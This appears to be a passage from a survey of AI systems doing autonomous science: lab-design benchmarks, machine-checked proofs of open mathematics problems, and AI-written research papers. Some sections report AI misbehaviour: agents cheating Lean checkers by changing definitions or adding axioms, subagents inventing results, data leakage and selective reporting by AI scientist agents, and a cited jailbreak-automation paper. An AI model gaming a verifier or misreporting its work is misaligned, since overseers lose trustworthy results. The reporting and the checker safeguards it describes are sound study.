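A campaign counts as a success only if the agent passes two gates. The discovery gate uses the ledger to check whether the agent measured enough good designs. In the alloy campaign, the best materials lie in two separate regions, and nobody tells the agent how many there are. It has to find at least six of the ten best alloys in each, or five in one and nine in the other. The learning gate checks how well the delivered program ranks the designs the agent never saw.

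The ranking score is called normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. It rewards a program for putting the best designs near the top:

NDCG@*k* = (1/*Z*) × Σ *r*(*i*) / log₂(*i* + 1), summed over positions *i* = 1 to *k*

Here *r*(*i*), the relevance of the design in position *i*, is the amount by which its true score exceeds a baseline, or zero if it does not. The logarithm makes lower positions count for less. *Z* is the sum for a perfect ranking, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

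Suppose there are only three designs, and the program ranks them in an order whose relevances are 3, 0 and 2. The sum is 3/log₂2 + 0/log₂3 + 2/log₂4 = 3 + 0 + 1 = 4.00. The ideal order is 3, 2, 0, which gives 3 + 2/1.585 + 0 = 4.26. The NDCG is 4.00/4.26, or 0.94. The alloy campaign requires an NDCG of 0.65 over the top 20 positions.

An agent can find good designs without learning what makes them good. Wen and Liu tested simple strategies that pass either the discovery gate or the learning gate, but not both. In a campaign on chemical reaction conditions, they cheated by directly selecting the 192 best conditions. The resulting score was more than twice what the discovery gate required, but a standard model fitted to those results failed the learning gate, probably because the data included so few bad conditions. Another strategy, spreading the measurements evenly over the iron-poor alloys,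 produced data good enough for a model to pass the learning gate, but it used too many measurements on mediocre alloys to pass the discovery gate.

Wen and Liu gave ten combinations of model and scaffold three attempts at each campaign, which makes 180 trials. Fifty-one succeeded.

| Campaign: what the agent looks for | Measurements allowed / pool | Passed, of 30 | Failed discovery only | Failed learning only | Failed both |
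|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More active versions of an enzyme that breaks down DNA | 384 / 20,000 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 17 |
| Sensor proteins that respond to lead but not zinc | 30 / 677 | 7 | 14 | 0 | 9 |
| Copper alloys that help turn carbon dioxide into propylene | 60 / 736 | 6 | 1 | 19 | 4 |
| Conditions for Suzuki–Miyaura coupling, a common reaction in drug chemistry | 192 / 2,764 | 12 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
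| Metal oxides that help split oxygen from water | 192 / 3,419 | 13 | 0 | 13 | 4 |
| Magnetic alloys with high coercivity | 64 / 604 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 21 |

GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, had the highest success rate, with 13 of 18 trials (72%). Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, succeeded in 12 of 18 (67%). GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in only 28% of its 18 trials, but they cost $6.91 in total, compared with $190.22 for Astra's.

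Every agent completed all its rounds and delivered a working program, so the failures came from decisions about what to measure and how to model it. The unsuccessful agents did learn something from their results, and by the second round they were picking good designs 2.0 to 7.6 times as often as random selection would. A common mistake was to keep exploiting an early success. In a trial on the enzyme campaign, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 195 good variants, more than the 190 required, but they were largely near-copies and fell into only 142 families, short of the required 175.

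A scripted strategy like one a scientist in the field might use passes all six campaigns, so even 72% is modest by comparison. The comparison favors the script, though, because Wen and Liu set the thresholds so that it would pass. They estimate that an expert would need 8 to 12 hours per campaign, but they compare the agents only with scripts, so nobody knows yet how often a human scientist would pass.

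### Whether agents change their minds

Choosing a good experiment does not help if the agent ignores the result. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) checked for this problem in more than 25,000 runs. These combined three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) with two scaffolds across eight domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses. In one, it had to identify the metals dissolved in a simulated solution by adding reagents to a limited amount of sample and observing what happened.

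To find out what success depends on, the team gave each model separate quizzes on the knowledge and the reasoning needed in each domain. They then built a statistical model to predict success on the full tasks from the quiz results, the scaffold and the kind of task. The base model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, and the scaffold for 1.5%. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that shares two authors with the study, cites these figures to argue that better scaffolds will not be enough. But the study compared only two fairly plain scaffolds, which differed mainly in how the model writes its commands, so the 1.5% is weak evidence about more ambitious ones.

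Ríos-García and colleagues also had a language model label the steps in a sample of runs. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* gives the sample size as 619. Human annotators checked 25 runs and largely agreed with the labels. In 68% of runs, the agent collected evidence but at some point went on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. It revised a belief because a result contradicted it in only 26% of runs.

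The last figure probably overstates how stubborn agents are, since it is a share of all runs, including any in which the agent's first idea was right. Agents also ignored evidence most often in the procedural tasks (82%), where this may do little harm, but they still ignored it in 60% of runs that depended on testing hypotheses. The models are also old now (GPT-4o dates from 2024).

Yu and colleagues found the same weakness in a newer but small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In about a quarter of its failures on NewtonBench and ActiveSciBench-Chem, it identified evidence against its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. To address this, they propose a scaffold called EpiCompass. After each experiment, the scaffold checks every hypothesis so far against all the results and has the model update its confidence in each one. The model must also review the whole record before submitting an answer.

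On NewtonBench, EpiCompass raised the model's accuracy from 46.6% to 60.9% and reduced the share of runs with this kind of stubbornness from 15.7% to 9.5%. A scaffold can evidently help a good deal if it makes the model take account of its evidence. EpiCompass did less to improve the choice of what to investigate, as the share of runs in which the agent searched too narrowly fell only from 16.9% to 14.8%.

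An agent can reach a correct answer without using its evidence well. In *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, coding agents tried to rediscover a known method of identifying particles in a physics simulation. In 4 of 20 attempts with the main model, and 4 of 8 with two other models, they got results that looked right through faulty reasoning, and that reasoning failed when conditions changed.

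### What simulated and replayed experiments leave out

A recorded dataset contains only the measurements that somebody chose to make. In Autonomous Science Bench, an agent can't test a design from outside the pool, change the measuring method or repeat a suspicious measurement. The propylene campaign has similar limits, although it uses a model trained on experimental data instead of recorded results. Contamination is also possible because the source studies are public. Wen and Liu block websites known to hold the answers, but they can't remove what a model has memorised. They plan a version connected to a physical laboratory, which would address both problems.

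Invented laws make it much less likely that a system has memorised the answer, but they also guarantee that there is a law to find and that the world obeys it exactly. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that their worlds are small and that the only measurement error in them is random noise. In one DiscoverPhysics world, Opus 4.7 still explained the physics well when the researchers raised the noise to 50%, because it designed experiments to reduce the noise's effect. A badly calibrated instrument is a harder problem, because repeating the measurement doesn't remove the error.

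Bisht and colleagues argue that physical experiments are slow and give only partial answers that need interpretation. If a months-long attempt to make a new material fails, the material may be unstable, the temperature may have been wrong, or the supplier may have sent a poor batch of a reagent. Experienced researchers often know which cause to suspect, but they rarely write this knowledge down, so models have had little chance to learn it. A replayed campaign does not test this knowledge, because every valid order immediately returns a usable measurement and an invalid one carries no penalty.

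## Proofs of open mathematical problems

Open mathematical problems, meaning those that nobody is thought to have solved, are a strong test of an autonomous discovery system. A model can't have memorised a solution if none exists, and a successful proof is itself a discovery. The results are also less ambiguous than in laboratory work, where a failed experiment can leave a researcher unsure what went wrong. A proof is either valid or it isn't, and a proof assistant can often check it even when the examiners don't know the answer.

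Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that in 2026 GPT-6 Astra disproved a conjecture from 1931 by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The conjecture is about sets of *n* whole numbers in which every group of numbers has a different sum. Powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, always have this property, but the largest number can be slightly smaller, as in 3, 5, 6 and 7. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. The disproof shows that, however small the fraction, there are sets whose largest number is below that fraction of 2^*n*.

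### What a Lean check establishes

A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks whether every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. If the kernel accepts the proof, then that exact formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions, according to *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). This holds however long the proof is and whether or not anyone can follow it. But acceptance does not establish that the statement is the one mathematicians had in mind, or that it is new or important.

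Translating a problem into Lean can go wrong in subtle ways. Researchers at Google DeepMind ran a proof-searching agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, and it settled nine. One of the problems involved the density of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. This share may keep fluctuating as one counts higher, so mathematicians define density in several ways. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the agent disproved the conjecture under one definition and proved it under another, while a third version remains open. Lean correctly verified both proofs, but only a person could judge which version Erdős meant.

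Checking a statement is usually far less work than checking a proof. The November 2026 Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is more than 17 million lines long, according to *Levent Alpöge’s AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026). To know what it proves, experts only have to read the final theorem and the definitions behind it. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) pointed out that they still had to do this after Lean had accepted the proof. They could compare the theorem with a formal statement of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, in 2025 (*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 2025). The Lean and Mathlib communities have since verified the proof, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

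An agent might also try to cheat the checker by changing a definition so that the theorem becomes trivial, adding the conclusion as an axiom, or switching off part of the checking. Adamczewski and Bloom guard against this with a program called Comparator, which keeps its own copy of the statement and definitions. It rejects any submission that alters them or adds an axiom, and it runs the whole proof through the kernel again where the agent can't interfere. These precautions are necessary because a swarm of agents at Google DeepMind has already cheated on a set of Lean conjectures.

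### The main cases

Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia drafts, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language. It worked through 700 open Erdős problems from a public list and produced 13 results, some of which were existing solutions it had found in the literature. Bloom, who runs the list, thinks many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only a straightforward change to a known technique. He makes an exception for three famous ones, including the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026.

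Three later results concern the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, which mathematicians extend to complex values of *s*. Its "nontrivial" zeros, a particular set of values of *s* at which it equals zero, govern the spacing of the prime numbers. They all lie in a strip where the real part of *s* is between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that they all lie on the strip's centre line, where the real part is 1/2.

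Gusev and Bernal Neira recount that in August 2026 an Anthropic employee with no training as a mathematician told an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. The employee left every mathematical choice to the model. Claude generated more than 600 ideas, coordinated about 60 other agents and wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). It did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that more than 66% of the zeros lie on the centre line, compared with the previous record of about 42%. Mathematicians then read and condensed the argument, reviewers probed specific gaps, and Lean confirmed the proof.

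In October, OpenAI released a proof that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) explain in *On mass-produced math* that this keeps the number of primes below *x* within roughly *x*^(7/8) of its predicted value. The full Riemann hypothesis reduces that limit to roughly the square root of *x*. For the approximately 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, the possible error falls from around 10²¹ to around 10¹². Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis with Claude in November. Their proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the claim to a larger family of functions.

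The other famous problem is about the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids such as water and air:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = *ν*∆*u* − ∇*p* + *f*

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, *ν* its viscosity and *f* an outside force. A further equation requires that the fluid does not compress. In September 2026, about ten thousand agents running an internal OpenAI model proved that a smooth force can drive a three-dimensional flow to a singularity in finite time. At a singularity, some quantity becomes infinite and the equations stop describing the flow.

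The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations stay smooth. Of the problem's several versions, the proof settles the one with an outside force, but not the one with *f* = 0, which is what most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem. The institute nonetheless said that the prize problem "has apparently been settled". OpenAI has said it won't claim the money. The agents worked for 88 hours, with another 17 for the Lean proof, and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that the run would have cost a customer several million to about ten million dollars.

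OpenAI's much broader release of 6 October contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). Leech and colleagues, writing four days later, report that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the problems and special cases for another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%, though nobody had yet confirmed that their formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

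Some of the proofs also depend on others. A 62-page paper shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so an error in either would leave a gap in it.

| Case | Who chose the problem | Who steered | Scale | Who or what checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
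| Aletheia on Erdős problems | Researchers, from a public list | The agent | 700 problems | Human experts |
| Zeta zeros, August 2026 | An employee with no mathematical training | Claude | About 60 subagents; 31 million tokens | Mathematicians, then Lean |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force, September 2026 | OpenAI | The agents, though the origin of the ideas is in dispute | About 10,000 agents; 88 hours | Lean |
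| OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 | OpenAI | Mostly one agent, after one prompt | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result, on average | Lean for 42% of problems at first |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Alpöge | Alpöge, then increasingly Claude | About six weeks | Lean, then the Lean and Mathlib communities |

### How much the systems did alone

People supplied the problem in all five cases. In the October release they often supplied little else. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of those results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI did not use the standard procedure for the proof about zeros above 7/8, and Leech and colleagues infer that this proof took far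 more computing.

Human guidance played a large part in the most famous proof. In an account quoted by Mowshowitz, Alpöge says he had Claude combine two quite different ideas that already appeared in a simplified setting, and guided the work towards the right counterpart of that setting. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." To handle a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested repeating a construction called a theta lift about √*X* times in a chain. Alpöge singles out this suggestion and expected it to astonish other mathematicians.

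In August, Claude had no mathematical guidance and made only partial progress. Comparing that attempt with this one doesn't show how much expert guidance helped, because Claude may have improved between August and November, and Alpöge had new mathematics to build on. His own timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. Nobody has reported a controlled test in which the same model attempts the same hard problem with and without an expert.

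Even if no one intervenes during a run, the proof may depend heavily on people's ideas. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed a method that uses a rough force to produce singularities in fluids. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge spent about a year using Claude and Codex to extend it to smooth forces. They posted proofs for two related systems of equations the day before OpenAI announced its result. Buckmaster says that OpenAI started its run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts to Codex. Gusev and Bernal Neira report the dispute without trying to settle it.

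People also did much of the work after some of the runs. In August, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra on problems on which no one had made progress for at least a decade. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that people prepared the papers together with the model, which converted the proofs into Lean. Alpöge then said that a public Claude model had reproduced about half of the results within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access.

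### How many problems were attempted

A system's success rate cannot be calculated without knowing how many problems it attempted. OpenAI said that each of the August results cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted that the company did not say how many problems it had spent that much on without solving them. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao observed that developers announce successes but not failures, and that the cost, the amount of human help and the overlap with earlier literature are often unclear.

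OpenAI disclosed more in October, publishing procedures for revising and citing the papers, the number of problems attempted, estimates of computing power, and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains that the company decided how to release the results by drawing on advice and public recommendations from an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI was still looking for a community-run host for the papers that would meet the group's guidelines.

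With a denominator, it becomes possible to calculate a rate:

| Attempt | Tried | Settled or advanced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia | 700 problems | 13, including literature finds | 1.9% |
| Google DeepMind's Lean agent | 353 formal statements | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, October release | About 4,000 problems | 372, of which about 234 claimed as full solutions | 9.3%, or 5.9% for full solutions |
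| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős | 68 conjectures | 2 | 2.9% |

These rates can't be used to rank the systems, because the difficulty of the problems and the budgets varied greatly. Only the last row comes from a test that gave several models the same problems, budget and number of attempts, all fixed in advance. Bloom chose interesting, difficult problems whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found them. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours, an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, and no internet access. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra settled two, and four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, settled none.

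Requiring a Lean proof probably makes the score underestimate the models' mathematical ability. A model with a correct argument can run out of money while proving a standard theorem in Lean that Mathlib lacks.

Adamczewski and Bloom also let Astra try again, often with a larger budget. It settled one of its two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four. Across all attempts it settled three more, including Erdős's conjecture from 1931, which it disproved in two of four attempts. But 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures all failed. METR similarly found that an agent tends to succeed at a given task either nearly every time or almost never. More attempts do find more proofs, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the fixed test.

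Cost estimates can easily leave out failed attempts. At $300 an attempt and two successes in 68, each proof costs about $10,000. OpenAI's figure of three hours of ChatGPT Pro is an average over the results it published, not over the roughly 4,000 problems it tried. If the failures used as much computing as the successes, the average computing per result would be nearly 11 times as high, which would still be modest for many of these results.

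### First Proof

When a system fails on an open problem, nobody can tell whether a solution was within reach. The First Proof project avoids this by using problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research, with short proofs they have never made public. OpenAI thinks that at least five of its ten proofs from the pilot round in February 2026 are probably correct. It initially thought the same of its proof for problem 2, but changed its mind after the official commentary and further analysis by mathematicians. It also described some manual interaction with its models, so its attempt was not a clean test of autonomy.

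In the second round, the organisers ran four systems themselves on ten new problems. The answers were in ordinary prose, and thirty expert referees graded them without knowing who or what had written them. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best system got six or seven of the ten basically right. The count is uncertain because the referees accepted proofs with small, easily fixed flaws, and some answers were borderline.

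ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five right on its own. The winning system had the same model at its core, but when the model got stuck, it could consult other language models, including Claude and Gemini. The scaffold therefore seems to have made a real difference here, whereas Ríos-García and colleagues attributed 1.5% of explained variance to their two simpler scaffolds. Some attempts cost almost $1,000 and still ended in a wrong answer. Citations were often missing, which a Lean check would not have caught. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said that people might call these omissions plagiarism if a human had made them.

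All four systems relied on publicly available models from before GPT-6, so their scores are out of date as a measure of what AI can prove. The round is more useful as evidence of how much work grading takes. A room full of experts worked intensively for two days to grade the proofs, and they would have to do so again for every new system.

### Systems that choose the problem and write the verifier

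Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes a research system that can also pick its own question and define success. In its autonomous mode, a person types a general goal and starts the run. The default goal is to find an open problem whose best known answer a program can check exactly, and to improve on that answer. The run then goes through these steps, with a fresh agent for each one that needs a language model:

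- A scout searches the literature, picks a problem, and writes a verifier along with test cases that have known results.
- Fixed software, which no agent can edit, runs the verifier on the test cases.
- An auditor checks that the problem is still open and tries to construct wrong answers that the verifier accepts. If the audit fails, the scout repairs the task.
- Several agents search for a better answer.
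- A checker that has never seen the verifier writes its own and tests the best answer with it.
- A final agent writes the report.

Ganesan launched three such runs in October 2026. Each took less than three hours, cost less than $10, and tied the existing record. In the first, the scout chose a problem about codes that can recover a message after two symbols go missing. It relied on a 2026 paper that gave the record as 215 codewords, but the auditor found a code with 223 on a public leaderboard. Without the audit, the system would probably have rediscovered a known code and reported it as a breakthrough.

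The second run had a fault that no check caught. The task was to find a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list into order, for 31 inputs. The record was 180 comparisons, and fewer is better. The scout entered the ends of the scoring scale in the wrong order, so a network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. The later steps pick the answer with the highest score, so the system would have left a new record in its archive without reporting it. The test cases didn't reveal the error because they tested whether the verifier computed the right values, not whether better answers scored higher.

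The search never found a valid network with 179 comparisons, so the fault did no harm. The closest candidate sorted all but one of the 2³¹ test inputs. But the example shows a weakness of letting a system define success for itself. The independent checker confirmed that the answer was valid, but nobody had set it up to check whether the search was going in the right direction. People make the same mistake, as Ganesan did on a chip-design task.

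The Infinity Machine set new records on four open problems in quantum information, but Ganesan had chosen those problems and written their verifiers. This does not establish that AI is worse at choosing problems, because the autonomous runs had only one search session each, while the runs on Ganesan's problems had several, and Ganesan revised the notes between sessions. On one of the four problems, the first session found nothing. In the second session, after Ganesan had changed the agents' instructions, an agent followed a direction that the notes listed as untried and beat the record.

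### Solving problems and understanding them

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. In their view, AI companies harm mathematics and its community by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

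A person who solves a famous problem usually has to understand something new, and can then explain it to others. A machine-checked proof can come without that explanation. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that Alpöge posted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as computer code instead of a traditional paper. He expects mathematicians to simplify it enormously, but until they do, they know that the hypothesis is true but can't learn much about why.

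Gusev and Bernal Neira share the worry that people can rush to announce results before understanding them, writing them up carefully and crediting earlier work. But they don't think that using AI on famous problems is itself harmful. They argue that anyone with access to the models can do it, so it will continue whether or not the companies stop, and they would rather discuss how research institutions should adapt. This is a better answer to a call for the companies to hold back than to the medallists' main point, since a proof that nobody understands provides no more insight if an amateur produces it.

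The advisory group OpenAI consulted takes a position closer to the medallists'. It called the October release "the beginning, not the completion, of the process of human understanding" and said that mathematical research can't consist only of understanding what AI companies produce. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on the major results.

Bloom's experience with the 1931 problem suggests what this work involves. Astra's disproof uses a sequence of matrices with particular properties to build the sets of numbers. While trying to understand it, Bloom rewrote the argument in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found this more natural. His version gave other mathematicians a better chance of using the idea elsewhere.

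Understanding also matters for finding the next question. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark measures only the ability to solve problems, and that Erdős was as famous for the questions he asked as for the theorems he proved. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statement of a crucial intermediate result is often much harder than proving it. An agent working on a famous conjecture has to find such statements itself, and the successful proofs are evidence that it sometimes can. But the agent is given a final statement to prove, which a researcher starting a new line of work doesn't have.

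## Whole research projects judged by human reviewers

No program can judge a research paper the way Lean can check a proof, so people have to decide whether an AI system's paper asks a worthwhile question, tests it fairly and draws the right conclusion. One approach is blind peer review, in which developers submit AI-written papers to a conference or workshop and the reviewers don't know which ones an AI system wrote. The other is the shadow evaluation, in which the graders know that an AI system wrote the paper and have already spent months working on the same question.

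### The AI Scientist

In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners became the first to get a fully AI-generated paper through peer review. Their system, The AI Scientist, starts from a broad topic in machine learning. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe how it works when it writes all its own code:

- The system builds up an archive of research ideas, each with a hypothesis and an experimental plan. It searches the literature and discards ideas that are too close to existing work.
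- It writes and runs the experiments in four stages: a first working version, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove parts of a method to see what each contributes. Each stage tries many versions of the code, and the best one becomes the starting point for the next.
- It writes the paper section by section from its notes and plots, and spends 20 rounds looking for literature to cite.
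- An automated reviewer, also based on a language model, produces five reviews and combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

With the organisers' agreement, the team submitted three AI-generated papers to a workshop on negative results at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which. One of the three papers, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance. The other two scored too low to be accepted. The team withdrew the successful paper, as planned, to avoid setting a precedent before the field had agreed on rules for AI-generated papers.

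The workshop had a low bar for acceptance. It accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, so three typical submissions would have produced about two acceptances on average. The team itself judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference.

People also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, although they didn't edit them. Yamada and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same three papers without this help, along with others and at greater cost. That is a fair defence of the papers, but an unattended system would also have to select its own best work, which people did here.

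### Zochi, and four attempts with the failures included

Zochi, a system from the company Intology, met a higher standard in 2025, when the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics accepted its paper on an automated way of getting language models to break their safety rules. Kirgis and colleagues note that people helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the reviewers. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) nevertheless states that no AI-generated paper has yet met the standard of a main conference. That is true only if the human help means Zochi's paper doesn't count as AI-generated.

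Developers rarely describe their failed projects. An exception is *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, a January 2026 report on four attempts to turn an idea into a paper. Six agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the planning and evaluation, and Claude Code did the programming and writing. Three of the four attempts failed. In one, the agents made a mistake in the method they were supposed to compare against and eventually abandoned the project's main idea. In another case, the system tested a hypothesis even though its baseline performed 95% below the published level, which made any comparison meaningless.

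The fourth attempt produced a paper for Agents4Science 2025, a conference that requires an AI system as the main author and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. The paper tested a way to detect attempts to trick a model by checking whether its answers to the same prompt vary. When the method failed, the system investigated why and found that well-trained models refuse in such uniform language that their answers look safe. This was the only project of the four that needed no complex training or coordination between agents, so its mistakes were easier to repair. The researchers estimate that the work was 95% autonomous, but the remaining 5% included choosing the idea and toning down exaggerated claims.

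### How much an acceptance proves

Peer review is a noisy measure of quality even for papers written by humans. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, had two separate committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and that repeating the process would have led to the rejection of about half the accepted papers.

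These two figures are consistent. Suppose that each committee accepts 250 of 1,000 papers and that they disagree about 250. Then the first committee alone accepts 125 papers and the second alone accepts another 125, so the second rejects half of the papers that the first accepts.

Because reviewing is so noisy, a developer can get a weak system's work accepted by submitting often. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of ten gets in is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An AI system can write ten papers cheaply, and the developer doesn't have to disclose the rejections. The AI Scientist's developers avoided this problem by submitting to only one venue and reporting all three outcomes.

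Reviewers also see little of how the work was done. NeurIPS asks them to examine a paper's main arguments, not to verify every line, and many review papers outside their own specialism. Kasirzadeh (2025), with Ziming Luo and Nihar Shah, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* describes four faults that such reviewers could easily miss: the systems chose benchmarks on which high scores were easy, let test data leak into training, misused performance measures, and selected results after seeing how they came out.

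Selective reporting is hard to detect. Suppose a system tries 20 equally good versions of a method, and their test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 20 will score on average about 1.9 points above the true level. If the paper presents only that version, a reviewer can't tell whether the score reflects luck or progress. The talk shows that the systems committed these faults, but gives no figures for how often they committed each one.

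### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues designed shadow evaluations to avoid these weaknesses. The agent works on an unpublished question, so it can't look up the answer, and graders review its work as they would a conference submission.

The first two questions came from papers under review at NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper asks whether developers can break down a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The TabPFN paper asks how to design an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when new data have changed enough to make the model less accurate, but ignore harmless changes. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at a promising approach.

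For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw scaffold received $3,000 for model calls, additional credit for GPUs, its own computer and full internet access. It could delegate work to subagents and get AI reviews of its drafts from three outside tools and a subagent that saw only the finished paper. It had five days, later extended to six.

Both papers were clear rejections:

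| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

People intervened three times. They fixed a bug in OpenClaw that kept crashing the sessions, though each restart lost some of what the agent had been working on (14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run). They gave the agents the extra day after both had submitted drafts that their own AI reviewer rated a weak reject. They also asked for a rewrite because the prose was incomprehensible. The extra day and the rewrite could only have helped, so the scores are, if anything, too high.

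The engineering went well. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty rented computers, and wrote literature reviews that impressed the graders. Their first hypotheses were also similar to the ones the human authors had started with. The trouble came afterwards, and the team identified five kinds of failure in the logs:

- The agents had poor judgment about what makes research publishable. They tested ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and rejected them on that evidence. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that none could. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.
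- They responded to criticism without creativity. When an AI review found a basic flaw in the design, they narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning the study.
- They didn't backtrack far enough. The TabPFN agent discarded six approaches in its first 14 hours and never looked for a fundamentally new one, although it had more than 100 hours left.
- They misjudged their resources. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.
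- They drifted from their instructions as the runs went on. Both papers exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, which is enough for rejection without review.

The team checked the logs and code for reward hacking and found no significant cases. In this test, reward hacking would mean winning a good review with an impressive but unsupported claim. The agents tended instead to start with ambitious claims and drop them when experiments contradicted them, though some of the collaborators still thought settling so early for a negative result was similar to reward hacking. Subagents misreported or invented results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five.

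Before the runs, twelve collaborators had forecast what would happen. Not all of them answered every question.

| Possible outcome | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The authors rate the paper a weak accept or better | 30% (median) | No |
| The agent gets stuck in errors it can't resolve | 9 of 11 expected it | No |
| It reports results selectively | 7 of 11 expected it | The team found no evidence of this |
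| It misreports or lies about an experiment | 4 of 11 expected it | Subagents did, but not in the final papers |
| It takes shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not | 10 of 12 expected it | Yes |
| The paper has obvious formatting errors | 7 of 11 expected it | Yes |

The forecasters were too pessimistic about engineering and honesty, but they were better at predicting the main weakness. Seven of the twelve named creativity and judgment when asked what would cause a failure.

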